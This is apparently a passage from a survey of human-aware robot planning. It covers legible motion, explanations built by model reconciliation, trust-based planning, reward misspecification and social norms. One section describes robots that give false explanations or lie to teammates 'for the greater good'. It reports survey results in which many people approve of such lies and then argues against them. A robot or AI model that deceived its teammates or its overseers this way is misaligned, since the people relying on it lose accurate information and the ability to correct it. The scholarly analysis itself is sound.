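In the first of two studies, each with 45 people, participants moved more smoothly when the robot signalled which side it would pass on than when it signalled its destination, especially if it updated the side as they moved. They also rated the robot more competent and less demanding to deal with. In the second study, legible motion helped people move smoothly even when they were distracted, but their ratings did not consistently reflect this, so a designer who relied on ratings alone could miss the benefit.

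Goyal and colleagues represent inattention by dividing the wasted steps by a number before the observer compares them. If that number is 2 in the two-room example, the swerve raises the probability of A to 0.73 instead of 0.88. The robot could compensate by swerving more widely, but attentive people might find that strange.

Legible motion can also help when a person and a robot share control of a movement and the robot has to guess what the person wants. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), the robot moves in a way that shows which goal it has inferred, even if this initially takes it slightly off the direct path. People who see that it has guessed correctly can stop steering sooner. Their effort fell by 47 per cent in a simulation study and by 27 per cent with a physical robot.

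Newer methods produce legible motion with diffusion models, which learn from examples to generate movements. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) presents a method that lets a designer adjust how legible the motion is, but tests it only on simulated reaching tasks. According to *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026), an earlier diffusion method ignores how ambiguous the scene is and depends on hand-tuned weights. Ambiguity matters because a robot gains little from exaggerating its motion when its goal is already obvious.

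All these methods choose a signal for a particular observer, and other people may interpret it differently. Suppose a second person in the hall knows of a room C beyond A, and the swerve toward A lies on the shortest route to C. If this person initially thinks all three rooms are equally likely, then after seeing the swerve they will give C a probability of 0.71 and A only 0.26, even though the robot is going to A. Dragan and Srinivasa found a similar limit with three goals in a row. The most legible path to the middle goal is the direct one, because a curve to either side would suggest an outer goal.

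A robot with several observers could choose the movement that works best on average across them, or give priority to whoever most needs to know its goal. It could also say "I'm going to room A", which would be clear to both people in the hall if they could hear it.

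## Explanation: changing the expectation instead of the behaviour

A robot's movement can show people what it is about to do, but seldom why. Even if the search robot clearly turns toward the detour, its colleague still won't know about the rubble. The robot can mention the rubble in a message and keep the plan it rates best, and the colleague's expectation then changes to fit that plan.

In 2017, Chakraborti and colleagues criticised earlier explanations of plans as a "soliloquy" because the planner justified its plan using its own model. This suits an engineer who knows that model well, but not someone who understands the task differently. The researchers instead proposed model reconciliation, in which the robot compares its own model with its estimate of the person's model of the robot, and tells the person enough of the differences for the plan to make sense.

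### The fewest facts that make a plan look best

One example is Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm. It has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. Someone who doesn't know this expects it to pick up a block, drive across the room and put the block down, so the tucking looks like wasted effort. The robot can correct this expectation by telling them one fact, that it cannot drive until it has tucked in its arm.

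In general, the robot looks for the smallest set of facts E such that

cost of π in (M + E) = lowest cost of any plan in (M + E)

Here π is the robot's own best plan, M is the person's model of the robot, and M + E is that model after the person has taken in the facts. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation complete if π is the best plan in M + E, and minimally complete if no shorter explanation achieves this. They require π to be the best plan, not just one that would work, because people usually want to know why the robot chose this plan over another.

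To find E, the planner writes each model as a list of facts about the starting state, the goal, and the preconditions, effects and costs of actions. It starts from the person's list and changes one item at a time to match the robot's. After each change, it works out which plan would now look best. It tries smaller sets of changes before larger ones, so the first set that makes the robot's plan look best is the shortest explanation.

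The search robot's colleague has two false beliefs, which gives the planner four models to check:

| What the robot tells the colleague | Corridor | Side passage | Detour | Route that looks best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 7 | 9 | Corridor |
| Rubble blocks the corridor | 12 | 7 | 9 | Side passage |
| The side passage is narrow | 5 | 11 | 9 | Corridor |
| Both facts | 12 | 11 | 9 | Detour |

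If the robot mentions only the rubble, the colleague will expect the robot to take the side passage, at a cost of 7, and the detour will still puzzle them, so the robot has to give both facts. Mentioning the rubble alone still helps a little, because it cuts the difference in cost between the detour and the route that looks best to the colleague from 4 to 2. *Online Explanation Generation for Human-Robot Teaming* (2019) describes explanation as shrinking this gap, with the plan making full sense once the gap is zero.

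### Explanations that survive later news

A complete explanation can stop working when the person learns something else that is true. Suppose the building also has a courtyard. The colleague thinks its gate is locked, and that crossing the courtyard would cost 6 if the gate were open. In fact the gate is open, but floodwater raises the cost to 15. Given the same two facts about the corridor and the side passage, the colleague still thinks the detour is best, because they believe nobody can get into the courtyard. If a firefighter then mentions that the gate is open, the colleague will wonder why the robot isn't crossing the courtyard at a cost of 6.

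Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no further correction to the person's model can invalidate it. Here the robot would also have to mention the flood, bringing the explanation to three of the four possible facts. It could leave out the gate, because a colleague who knows about the flood will prefer the detour whether or not the gate is open. To find the shortest monotonic explanation, the planner starts with the robot's own model, adds the person's errors back in, and looks for the largest set of errors in which no combination makes the plan look wrong. The explanation corrects all the errors outside that set.

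The researchers tested both searches on standard planning problems, after deleting random preconditions and effects to create the person's model:

| Problem set | Differences between the models | Facts in a minimally complete explanation | Facts in a minimal monotonic explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 10 | 2 to 3 | 3 to 5 |
| Planetary rover | 10 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 |
| Delivering packages | 5 | 4 to 5 | 4 to 5 |

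For the rover, the robot could leave at least eight of the ten differences out of its explanation. In the delivery problems it had to mention nearly all of the differences, so a short explanation isn't always possible.

The search can also be slow, since it has to solve a planning problem for every model it checks. Two of the block-stacking problems took 2 and 18 seconds with three differences, but 48 seconds and nearly two hours with ten. A quicker version replaced the full check for the best plan with simpler tests. It usually found explanations of the same length, but in two delivery problems it returned three facts where a complete explanation needs five.

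People seem to explain plans in a similar way. *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*, a later survey of this work by Chakraborti and colleagues, summarises experiments in which participants explained a robot's route to someone with a different map. They listed all the differences between the maps when they could communicate freely, and a minimal set when the researchers restricted communication. Participants who received complete explanations could tell the best plans from merely workable ones.

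Length is only one measure of a good explanation. A plan may have several minimal explanations, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that people value some more than others even though they are formally equivalent. A person may also want to ask about a specific alternative. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), the planner treats that alternative as an extra constraint on the problem. If the colleague asked "Why not the side passage?", the robot would plan again with that route forced on it and could report a cost of 11 instead of 9. The robot would not need to estimate what the colleague believes, but the colleague might still wonder why a route that appears to cost 7 costs 11.

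### Choosing between conforming and explaining

Messages take time and attention, so the robot must weigh explaining against doing what the person expects. Suppose conveying each fact adds c to a plan's total, in the same units as the routes, and α is the reconciliation weight from the earlier comparison of the routes. The search robot then has three sensible options: take the corridor silently, for a total of 12; take the detour silently, for 9 + 4α; or take the detour and explain it, for 9 + 2c. Explaining gives the lowest total when 2c is less than both 3 and 4α.

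| α and c | Corridor, no message | Detour, no message | Detour, both facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1, c = 1 | 12 | 13 | **11** |
| α = 1, c = 2 | **12** | 13 | 13 |
| α = 0.25, c = 1 | 12 | **10** | 11 |

In the second row, sending messages adds too much to the total, perhaps because the radio link is poor, so the robot conforms. In the third, a surprise matters so little that the colleague is better off without the interruption. The robot could also mention only the rubble and take the side passage, but the total for this option, 11 + c, is never the lowest.

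Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2019), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations for Human-Aware Planning*, describe a planner called MEGA that makes this choice while it plans. It minimises

number of facts + w · (cost of π − lowest possible cost)

where π must be the best plan in the person's updated model. The weight w sets how many facts the robot would convey to save one unit of task cost. The researchers call it α, but it works in the opposite direction to the reconciliation weight, since a higher value makes the robot conform less and explain more. MEGA also rules out unexplained surprises, so it would never consider the silent detour. For the search robot it compares 3w for the corridor, 1 + 2w for the side passage with one fact, and 2 for the detour with two. It switches from the corridor to the detour at w = 2/3. If the side passage cost 10 instead of 11, MEGA would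 choose it for any w between 0.5 and 1.

A robot that only tries to conform cannot do so when the person expects something impossible. Planning and explaining together also solves this problem. In the researchers' demonstration, a commander expects a Fetch robot to use a path that rubble has permanently closed, so even the robot's least surprising plan needs an explanation. With a low weight, the robot clears a different passage and reports one change to the map, while with a high weight it takes a shorter way through a collapsed wall and reports three changes.

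In a test of MEGA's plans, 27 people each saw routes on 12 maps that might differ from the robot's. Participants earned 50 points for correctly judging whether a route was the best one and lost 20 for a mistake. They could ask for an explanation, which took 5 points off their score.

| Plan | Average number of facts | Average task cost |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's best | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Balanced | 1 | 8.5 |
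| Expected | None | 16 |

By these averages, the balanced plan is worth choosing only if conveying a fact counts as between 2 and 7.5 units of task cost. Below that range, the robot should take its best plan and explain it fully. Above it, the robot should conform to what people expect. These limits are rough because the averages come from different sets of maps.

Participants asked for explanations about as often for balanced plans as for the robot's best ones, and less often for expected plans. Balanced plans therefore shorten the explanation without reducing how often people ask for one. Participants also asked almost a third of the time when the plan was the best one on their own map, and failed to ask 20 to 25 per cent of the time when it wasn't. The comparison between plan types uses only 13 responses to expected plans and 12 to balanced ones, and the scoring gave participants little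 reason not to ask. Participants fell into two groups, one much more cautious than the other. In an earlier version of the paper, Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that a robot could learn the weight from each person it works with.

### When to explain and what to say

A kitchen robot that explained every movement would soon annoy its owner. To find out when people want an explanation, Wang, Calandra and Klös gave 33 people written scenarios about a household robot (*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, 2025). In one, the owner asks the robot to put the used cups in the dishwasher. The robot is closer to the table, but it goes to the dishwasher first to open it, because it can't open the door with its hands full.

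Participants rated their surprise on a five-point scale and said whether they wanted an explanation. Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.9 to 5.6). The interval may be too narrow, because the 33 people gave 120 answers between them and one person's answers tend to resemble each other. Participants also rated six kinds of explanation for usefulness, from 1 to 5:

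| What the explanation contains | Average usefulness |
|---|---|
| The key circumstances behind the action | 4.4 |
| The same, plus an unnecessary action | 4.1 |
| Many of the robot's current beliefs | 3.9 |
| Many of its current intentions | 3.3 |
| Its overall goal | 1.6 |
| A single action | 1.5 |

These ratings support short explanations, as long as they contain the fact that accounts for the surprise. "I am cleaning the kitchen" is short but doesn't account for the surprise, because the owner already knows it.

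Wang and colleagues based two algorithms on their findings. The first lists, for each action, the actions a particular person expects to follow it. When the robot is about to do something that isn't on the list, it explains the action and then adds it to the list. The second algorithm collects the conditions that led the robot to adopt its current plan, and the next steps up to the one that will change those conditions. Both run in simulation, but the researchers haven't tested them with users. The list could fail if the robot does a familiar thing for a new reason. Once the search robot had explained its turn toward the detour, it would make the same turn next time without explaining it, even if workers had cleared the rubble and a fire was now the cause. The second algorithm also doesn't check which conditions the person already knows, whereas model reconciliation would.

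The timing of explanations can affect the team's results as well as people's opinions. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment that compared explaining always, on request and never in a virtual search-and-rescue task. Well-timed explanations improved the team's performance.

A robot with several things to say also has to decide on their order. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* describes a method that starts with whatever most increases the probability the listener assigns to the robot's actual plan. Ten people read descriptions of a warehouse robot's plan, one action at a time, and chose among three possible goals. The method began with sentences such as "I will grab a red circle", which ruled out other goals, and left "I will navigate to the central corridor" until later.

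After hearing a fifth of the plan, or about two actions, participants picked the right goal 85 per cent of the time. They needed half the plan to do as well when the robot described it backwards, and nearly all of it when the robot started from the beginning. This result is useful because robots in earlier research usually describe their plans from the beginning, although the study was small and used text on a screen. The result also concerns only what the robot is doing. The search robot's colleague already knows the goal and would learn most from "I'm taking the detour", but would still need to hear why.

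### Teaching people how a robot decides

An explanation usually covers one plan. People who work with a robot for months might do better to learn its policy, so that they can predict what it will do in situations they haven't seen. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* tests whether correcting wrong examples, a technique from mathematics teaching, helps people learn a policy. In the taxi and skateboard games described earlier, 39 people watched a robot's best routes, predicted its route on new maps and received feedback. One group did only this. Another also explained each prediction in writing, and a third corrected a wrong route based on a common mistake and explained what was wrong with it.

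The study did not confirm any of its six hypotheses. Its results do not establish the abstract's claim that the added exercises helped people remember the policy. Thirty people came back a day or so later for a second test. The two groups with extra exercises had improved slightly and the group without them had done worse, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.59 for the number of correct routes and 0.23 for the size of the errors). With only 8 to 12 people left in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

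Participants' written answers suggest that most tried to work out the robot's trade-offs, such as how many extra moves it would make to avoid mud. They generally predicted its routes better than those who mainly copied earlier examples, but only two people did that, so the comparison is weak. If it holds, a robot should tell people the trade-offs behind its choices as well as show them the choices.

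### What the listener does with an explanation

Model reconciliation assumes that a person takes in each fact, adds it to their model and works out the best plan again without error. The map experiment casts doubt on the last step, since participants often misjudged whether a plan was the best one. Sreedharan and colleagues note that the same search works with more realistic assumptions about which plans people expect, but a designer would still have to find out what those plans are.

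The effort of listening is also hard to measure. MEGA uses the number of facts to account for both the robot's limited radio link and the person's limited attention. "Rubble blocks the corridor" and "I can't lift anything while my battery is below 20%" each count as one fact. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge in the earlier version of their paper that this count leaves out how difficult a fact is to interpret.

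The robot may not know which facts the person lacks. In one example from *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*, it is unsure about four of its commander's beliefs, which leaves 16 possible models. It can look for a single explanation that works for all of them, but this may include things the commander already knows. Chakraborti and colleagues warn that redundant information can annoy people and lower their trust. They suggest that the robot ask a question first and continue only if the answer shows that more explanation is needed. For instance, it could ask whether the commander knows that a path has collapsed.

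Asking a question also takes some of the person's attention. Suppose stating a fact takes an amount c, asking whether the person already knows it takes q, and the chance that they do is p. Asking first then takes q + (1 − p)c on average, which is less than c only if q is below p · c. A question takes about as long as a single fact, so asking is rarely worthwhile when it could save only one sentence. It makes more sense when one answer could spare the person a long explanation.

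Listeners may also disbelieve the robot's explanation and still understand its plan, because they only have to accept that the robot believes what it reports. Suppose the colleague hears about the rubble but thinks the robot's camera has mistaken a fallen curtain for bricks. They will predict the detour correctly but think it a mistake, and they can tell the robot to drive through. If the robot had cleared the corridor without comment, nobody could have corrected it. Chakraborti and colleagues allow for this in their 2017 paper, where the person may accept the explanation or negotiate, perhaps changing the robot's model rather than their own.

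### Earning trust instead of explaining

People who trust a robot may stop checking what it does, and then its plans don't have to match their expectations or be explained. Zahedi and colleagues built a planner around this idea. It controlled the robot that switched to its lowest-cost plan in the experiment described earlier. The planner treats four levels of the person's trust as the states of a Markov decision process. At each level, the robot chooses between its lowest-cost plan and a plan that makes full sense to the person, if necessary after an explanation.

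A plan that makes sense raises trust by one level. The effect of an unexpected plan depends on ω, the probability that the person is watching, and on P, the probability that a person who watches such a plan keeps their level of trust:

- Trust rises with probability 1 − ω, because the person sees only that the robot finished the job.
- Trust stays the same with probability ω · P.
- Trust falls with probability ω · (1 − P).

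In the experiment, the researchers set P to 0 for the lowest-cost plan. They later estimated ω from participants' choices as 0.72, 0.64, 0.52 and 0.23, from the lowest level of trust to the highest. At the third level, an unexpected plan would therefore raise trust 48 per cent of the time and lower it 52 per cent of the time. At the top level, it would leave trust intact 77 per cent of the time. Under most of the settings they tried, the best policy was to conform to expectations at the two lower levels and take the lowest-cost plan at the two higher ones.

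Under the first of the three rules, trust can grow because nobody watched the robot, so people could come to rely on a robot that doesn't deserve it. The experiment gives some indirect evidence that people readily stop watching. The published statistics imply that the researchers excluded 27 of the 79 participants, about a third, for watching three or fewer of the ten rounds.

Those 27 people may have been sensible rather than careless. They earned an extra 100 points by labelling images instead of watching, and lost 200 if the robot failed. With those payoffs, even a participant who could reliably spot and stop a failing robot would do better not to watch if they thought it would succeed more than 60 per cent of the time. If a failure had lost them 2,000 points, they would have needed to be 95 per cent sure it would succeed. The experiment therefore can't show how closely people would supervise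 a robot in a collapsed building.

Other studies give more direct reasons for concern. In the study by Violette and colleagues, many people who saw a robot throw away a reusable thermos thought it had succeeded, so people can miss a mistake even when they are watching. In another study, participants followed a robot's instructions partly because they were enthusiastic about the experiment, so their compliance is not evidence that the robot had earned their trust. As a safeguard, Zahedi and colleagues suggest that a robot with an uncertain model could heavily penalize failures that happen while nobody is watching.

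Their experiment also didn't include a robot that explained itself. In the task that dominated the results, the expected plan had a cost 481 higher than the lowest-cost plan, so the robot could have followed the lowest-cost plan, added messages costing almost that much, and still had a lower total cost than by conforming. The large savings show that relying on trust has a lower cost than conforming in such a task, but they don't show that it has a lower cost than giving a short explanation. Zahedi and colleagues leave open whether people trust a robot as much when its plan makes sense only after an explanation as when it makes sense from the start.

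### Explanations the robot knows to be false

An explanation passes the formal test if it makes the robot's plan look best, so a false explanation can pass as well as a true one. The search robot could falsely report that a collapsed wall has cut the cost of the detour to 4. That one statement would lead the colleague to expect the detour, whereas a true explanation would take two. But the colleague would still believe that the corridor is clear, and might send a medic into it.

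Chakraborti and colleagues prevent this with a separate rule that every correction must agree with the robot's own model. In 2017 they noted that a planner without this rule could deceive people, which would raise serious ethical concerns. Even with the rule, the robot can say false things by mistake, since a faulty sensor can lead it to report rubble that isn't there. The rule also allows omissions, and the researchers acknowledge that a robot that finds out what someone knows in order to tell them less could be lying by omission. People also choose what to mention, and whether anyone can reasonably object to an omission depends on what they need the information for. A colleague who is about to send someone across the courtyard needs to hear about the flood, even if the robot can explain its own route without mentioning it.

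Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, argue that a robot could deceive its teammates without any malice or misunderstanding of what they want. It might share their goal, know more than they do, and calculate that a lie would help the team. They asked 147 people online to imagine searching a building after an earthquake. One group had a human teammate, another judged a robot's treatment of its human teammate, and a third had a robot teammate. Each group considered three cases:

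- A searcher falsely reports that an area is clear, so that the teammate will search elsewhere.
- A searcher whose winding route avoids several piles of rubble explains it by falsely claiming that one door is blocked.
- A searcher without a key obstructs the teammate's path, so that the teammate has to unlock a door that the searcher also needs.

Opinions on misleading a teammate were polarised. Every group was divided over the false report about the area, but more people approved of the lie about the door, including about 60 per cent when the teammate was a robot. When participants learned that the teammate would probably find out, support for that lie disappeared in every group except the one with a robot teammate. Overall, people judged a robot that misled a human much as they judged a human who did so.

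The survey's questions favoured approval, because they asked whether the untrue information was "fine" since it helped the team. The questions about the obstructed path used the same wording, although nobody had given any information in that case. No participant had been deceived or had relied on a false map. Chakraborti and Kambhampati present the results as a reason for debate and point out that a lie might save lives in a real search.

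The most relevant result for acceptability is that support dropped when the teammate would find out. Behaviour is acceptable only if people still approve of it once they know the relevant facts, which here include the lie itself, so approval that depends on the teammate not knowing is not enough.

Some untrue explanations may be harmless. *Explainable Autonomous Robots* (2021) describes a robot that solves a mathematical problem with a complex formula but explains the answer with a simple figure. Another robot breaks a cup, buys a new one and says it replaced the old one because it was dirty. The figure helps the listener understand the answer, but the story about the cup hides the robot's fault from someone who would want to know. The survey leaves open how far people will tolerate untrue explanations, and adds that accurate ones don't always build trust.

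*Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) helps tell such cases apart, though it doesn't discuss robots' routes. It defines an honest act as one that gives the other person good reason to trust someone to cooperate in a shared activity. The reason must be good in light of all the facts, whether or not the person knows them. By this standard, the lie about the door is dishonest even if nobody discovers it. The commander relies on the searchers to keep the map accurate, and an informed bystander would advise against trusting a searcher who adds false entries. The account also allows degrees of dishonesty, so a false entry that nobody will use is less serious than one that could send a medic the wrong way.

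The case for lying also depends on the truth taking too long to tell, and a robot can often avoid this by giving a shorter true explanation. Chakraborti and Kambhampati asked participants about a true alternative to the lie about the door, which was that the left and right blocks don't connect in the upper part of the map. Only 15 per cent of those with a human teammate opposed this explanation, and more than half approved, although the searcher hadn't used the fact to plan the route. Support was about ten percentage points higher when a robot gave the explanation. The search robot could likewise replace its two facts with "Both shorter routes are obstructed", which takes no longer to say than the lie about the detour and would keep the medic out of the corridor.

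## Preferences and social norms: what people want and what they think right

A person can understand a robot's plan and still dislike it. Some researchers therefore start from what people want or think right instead of what they predict the robot will do. On this view, a person's prediction is useful only as evidence of what they want or think right, and a robot that already has this information can ignore the prediction.

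People may want a robot to do something that nobody expects it to do. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LUDIUS*, describe a household robot that knows a blue cup contains wine because a man, Walter, has said so. A young child, Lily, thinks it is juice, asks for some and expects the robot to hand it over. If Walter is in another room, he expects nothing of the robot, because he doesn't know she has asked. He would still want it to move the cup out of her reach, since a refusal alone would leave the cup there.

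People may also expect behaviour that breaks a norm, as in the earlier example of a robot that always cuts in front of people in a corridor.

In the search example, the two aims can lead to different routes. Suppose medics have set up a treatment area on the detour, and rescuers have a rule against driving through treatment areas. The colleague wants the robot to take the lowest-cost route.

| What the robot aims at | Route | True cost |
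|---|---|---|
| What the colleague predicts | Corridor | 12 |
| What the colleague wants | Detour | 9 |
| What rescuers think right | Side passage | 11 |

### Rewards that miss what their author had in mind

A person who gives a robot a task often expresses it as a reward function, and may choose the rewards badly. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, define what goes wrong. They assume the person has certain outcomes in mind, such as that the robot reaches one state and never enters another. They call these outcomes expectations, though the person both predicts and wants them. Each expectation constrains x(s), a measure of how often the robot visits state s that gives later visits less weight. A state the person wants the robot to visit needs x(s) > 0, and a forbidden state needs x(s) = 0.

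The author accepts a reward function if every policy they think the robot might choose would meet all these expectations in their model of the robot. The function is misspecified if, in the robot's model, at least one optimal policy fails to meet at least one of them.

In an example from Mechergui and Sreedharan, a robot can press either of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, but the supervisor has mixed them up. The supervisor rewards the robot for pressing the switch they believe is safe, and the robot ends up in the unsafe state. Rewarding the other switch would produce the right outcome, but the supervisor would reject that reward because they would expect an accident. The researchers conclude that there may be no single "true" reward function that works in both the supervisor's model and the robot's, although some earlier methods try to recover one.

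The example depends on rewarding the robot for pressing a switch. If the supervisor could instead reward it for reaching the safe state, the robot would work out which switch leads there, and the same reward would work for both models. That is a good reason to reward outcomes where possible, but people often also put hints about how to do a task into the reward.

Mechergui and Sreedharan's method infers what a person may have expected of a robot from the reward they wrote for it. It assumes that the robot knows the person's model of it, and that the person expects optimal behaviour. The person can't have meant to forbid a state that some optimal policy in that model enters, or have been relying on the robot to visit a state that some optimal policy misses. The robot may therefore have to avoid any state that no optimal policy enters, and may have to visit any state that every optimal policy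 enters.

To sort the states, the robot uses linear programs, a standard form of optimisation in which the objective and the constraints are weighted sums. For each state, one program looks for an optimal policy that visits it as often as possible, and another looks for an optimal policy that never does. A further program then uses the robot's own model to look for a policy that respects all the possible expectations at once:

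minimise Σ d(s), subject to

x(s) = d(s) for each state the robot may have to avoid

x(s) + d(s) ≥ ε for each state it may have to visit

Here d(s) is zero or more and measures how far the policy violates the possible expectation about state s. The small minimum ε, such as 0.01, replaces "more than zero", which a linear program cannot express exactly.

If the total violation is zero, the robot follows the policy without asking questions. Otherwise it asks about the states where d(s) is above zero, in the form "Do I need to avoid this?" or "Do I need to visit this?" Each answer either confirms a possible expectation or removes it, and the robot tries again until it finds a policy or runs out of options.

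The search example shows a weakness in this method. On the colleague's floor plan, only the corridor is optimal. The robot infers that it may have to visit the corridor and the room, and may have to avoid the side passage and the detour. It can do all this by clearing the rubble, so it takes the corridor at a cost of 12 without asking. The program counts violated expectations but ignores task cost, so the robot never finds out that the colleague would have been happy with the detour. It would ask only if it could not get through the rubble.

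The researchers tested the method on five kinds of grid world. A simulated author had a slightly wrong model of each one, and always answered questions correctly. These are the averages for the largest grids:

| Test world | Questions asked | Time (seconds) | Expectations the rival method violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving walkway | 14.3 | 139 | 3.6 |
| Obstacles | 11.8 | 135 | 6.0 |
| Four rooms | 4.4 | 225 | 1.0 |
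| Puddles | 2.4 | 133 | 1.3 |
| Maze | 7.5 | 35 | 1.4 |

The new method violated none, which its design guarantees if the robot knows the author's model and gets correct answers. The first baseline, a simplified version of inverse reward design, tries to infer the true objective from the stated one. It was a weak baseline because it could not ask questions and the researchers had replaced its main inference step with a fixed rule. A second baseline that did ask questions solved none of the problems within 30 minutes.

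### Wishes that seem too obvious to state

A robot seldom knows exactly how a person pictures its task. In *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025) allow for many possible models of the person and look for goals that people don't mention because they expect them to be met anyway. In their example, a tourist who has never heard of the city's metro asks for a route to an art museum. The tourist expects to cross the river and pass through the centre, and may be looking forward to both without seeing a need to say so. If the robot sends them by metro, they reach the museum but miss the sights they may have wanted to see on the way.

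The river crossing is a bottleneck state in the tourist's model, meaning that every path to the goal passes through it. The method tests whether a state is a bottleneck by assigning a large penalty to it and a small reward to the goal. If the best policy still earns a positive return, it reaches the goal without passing through the state, so the state is not a bottleneck. The robot collects the bottlenecks from all the models the person might hold and works out which bottlenecks it can visit on one trip.

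The robot first asks about any bottleneck state it cannot reach. If the person wants to visit that state, no plan will work, and if they don't, the robot can ignore it. The robot needs the answer in either case, whereas a question about a state it can reach might turn out to be unnecessary.

On grids of 16 squares, this strategy needed an average of 2.0 to 3.3 questions, depending on the environment, while asking about every bottleneck took 3.7 to 4.8. On grids of 64 squares, it needed 3.2 questions instead of 11.6 in three of the four environments, and both approaches needed 3.2 in the fourth. Tulli and colleagues ran each configuration only three times and used simulated people, leaving user studies to later work.

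The method treats a question as worse than any amount of extra travel. If the robot can take the tourist past every landmark, it will do so without asking, even when the tourist is in a hurry. Tulli and colleagues suggest testing whether people would accept more questions if this made the robot more efficient.

### Norms as written rules

Both methods serve the person who sets the task, but that person's wishes say little about what the robot owes everyone else. Social norms cover some of this. The simplest way to make a robot follow a norm is to write it down as a constraint:

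minimise cost(π), subject to violations(π) = 0

As with the earlier safety limits, the robot cannot break the rule to improve its plan in other ways. A conventional planner needs a precise version of the rule, so someone has to mark the treatment area on its map. A robot controlled by a language model can be given the rule in words, but may misinterpret it.

Kim and colleagues tested the second option in a simulated house. A vision-language model, which handles images and text, received the robot's camera views, residents' remarks and relevant memories of the week so far. It output commands to the robot, such as to speak, fetch an object or hand it over. Another language model simulated the residents' reactions. In one set of 100 episodes, a family celebrated Seollal, the Korean Lunar New Year, and the robot had household rules to follow, such as serving elders before children. The two best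 models, Grok 4.7 and Claude Fable 5.2, each passed 87 per cent of these episodes.

To check whether models passed because they had already learned Korean customs, the researchers reversed the rules in 11 episodes, for example by telling the robot to serve children first, and tested seven models on them. Of the 77 combinations of model and episode, 57 had passed under the original rules, and 56 of those also passed under the reversed rules. The models were evidently following the stated rules. The test covers one family's customs, and the robot was always given the rules.

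### Norms learned from ratings and demonstrations

People follow many norms that they would never think to write down. One way to find them is to ask people to judge behaviour. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) used ratings from 555 people in the United States. The ratings covered 37 everyday behaviours in each of 15 situations, on a scale from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). In the study, AI models predicted the average ratings better than individual people did.

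A robot could use such averages as a first guess, but people disagreed considerably, so a robot that follows even an exact average may still offend a particular person. Each combination had about 40 ratings, and the typical standard error of the average was 0.32, which implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.32 × √40, or 2 points.

The ratings also concern what people do, and people may hold robots to different standards. In one experiment in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), participants judged how someone divided money with another person. They rated the divisions as less appropriate overall when a language model made them on a person's behalf than when a human did, but they rated the same division best in both cases. If the same holds for robots, ratings of human behaviour could identify the best action but overstate how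 acceptable the others are.

A robot can also learn by imitating examples. Kim and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on recordings of another model controlling the robot, scenes from a life simulation game, generated social scenarios and real-world demonstrations. None of the test episodes were in the training data. They scored whether the robot passed each episode and, separately, whether it attempted an appropriate response.

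| Test | Passed, before → after | Appropriate attempt, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Household rules | 35% → 54% | 53% → 64% |
| Several people's wishes | 20% → 36% | 42% → 54% |
| Safety | 30% → 47% | 60% → 55% |

Training improved the model's ability to carry out its decisions more than it improved the decisions themselves. Before training, the model often wrote a reply without giving the command to say it. After training, it passed the safety episodes more often, although its attempts were slightly less appropriate, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

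### Moving among people

A robot crossing a lobby has to notice what people are doing as well as where they are standing. Fang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *From Obstacles to Etiquette*, use a vision-language model for this. Their planner first finds three to six paths that avoid obstacles and the positions people are likely to reach in the next 2.4 seconds, then draws the paths as numbered lines on the camera image. The model describes each path, chooses one and gives a reason, while a faster controller steers and avoids collisions.

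The researchers took 4,851 images from recorded demonstrations of robots driving among people and had GPT-4o choose the path that best followed "common social conventions that most people obey daily". They then trained a smaller, faster model to make the same choices.

They then compared the system with five others on Spot, a four-legged robot, in four staged scenes. In one, a person on a ladder wiped a glass wall. In the others, two people talked as they walked, a photographer took someone's picture, and people queued at a vending machine. Each system had three attempts at each scene. The researchers measured how long the robot spent in a "social zone", which was either a 1.8-metre square at the ladder or the space between people doing something together. These are the average times in seconds for four of the systems:

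| System | Ladder: time to goal | Ladder: time in zone | Walkers: time to goal | Walkers: time in zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues' system | 28.5 | 0 | 28.5 | 0 |
| ViNT | 46.2 | 12.3 | 47.1 | 1.4 |
| GSON | 30.4 | 8.3 | 38.3 | 1.4 |
| VLM-Social-Nav | 32.2 | 0.7 | Over 90 | 0 |

ViNT often drove straight at the goal, even though it had learned from several navigation datasets, including the demonstrations that supplied Fang and colleagues' images. This suggests that demonstrations of considerate driving are not enough alone, though the systems differ in too many other ways to be sure. GSON detects groups of people and avoids them, so it was not designed to keep away from someone alone on a ladder.

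A robot can score perfectly on one social norm by breaking another that nobody is measuring. VLM-Social-Nav, for example, never came between the two walkers, but it stopped and turned on the spot in front of another pedestrian, blocking that person's way.

The researchers decided in advance what the robot ought to do in each scene, and people stood or walked where they were told. The results therefore show that the robot followed the chosen norms, but not whether passers-by would have found its behaviour acceptable. Fang and colleagues note that the model uses only the current image, so it can miss the end of a long queue. The model may also have no good path to choose if the planner has already discarded the best one.

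### Unspoken norms in household tasks

*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether vision-language models follow norms that nobody mentions. Its 550 simulated scenes covered 11 everyday tasks, such as crossing a road, fetching an object or using a dish. In each scene, the robot could reach its goal whether it followed the relevant norm or broke it. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro each saw the scene from the robot's viewpoint and wrote a plan. The researchers then repeated every scene with a hint about the type of norm, and again with the rule itself.

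| What the model was told | Reached the goal and followed the norm | Followed the norm |
|---|---|---|
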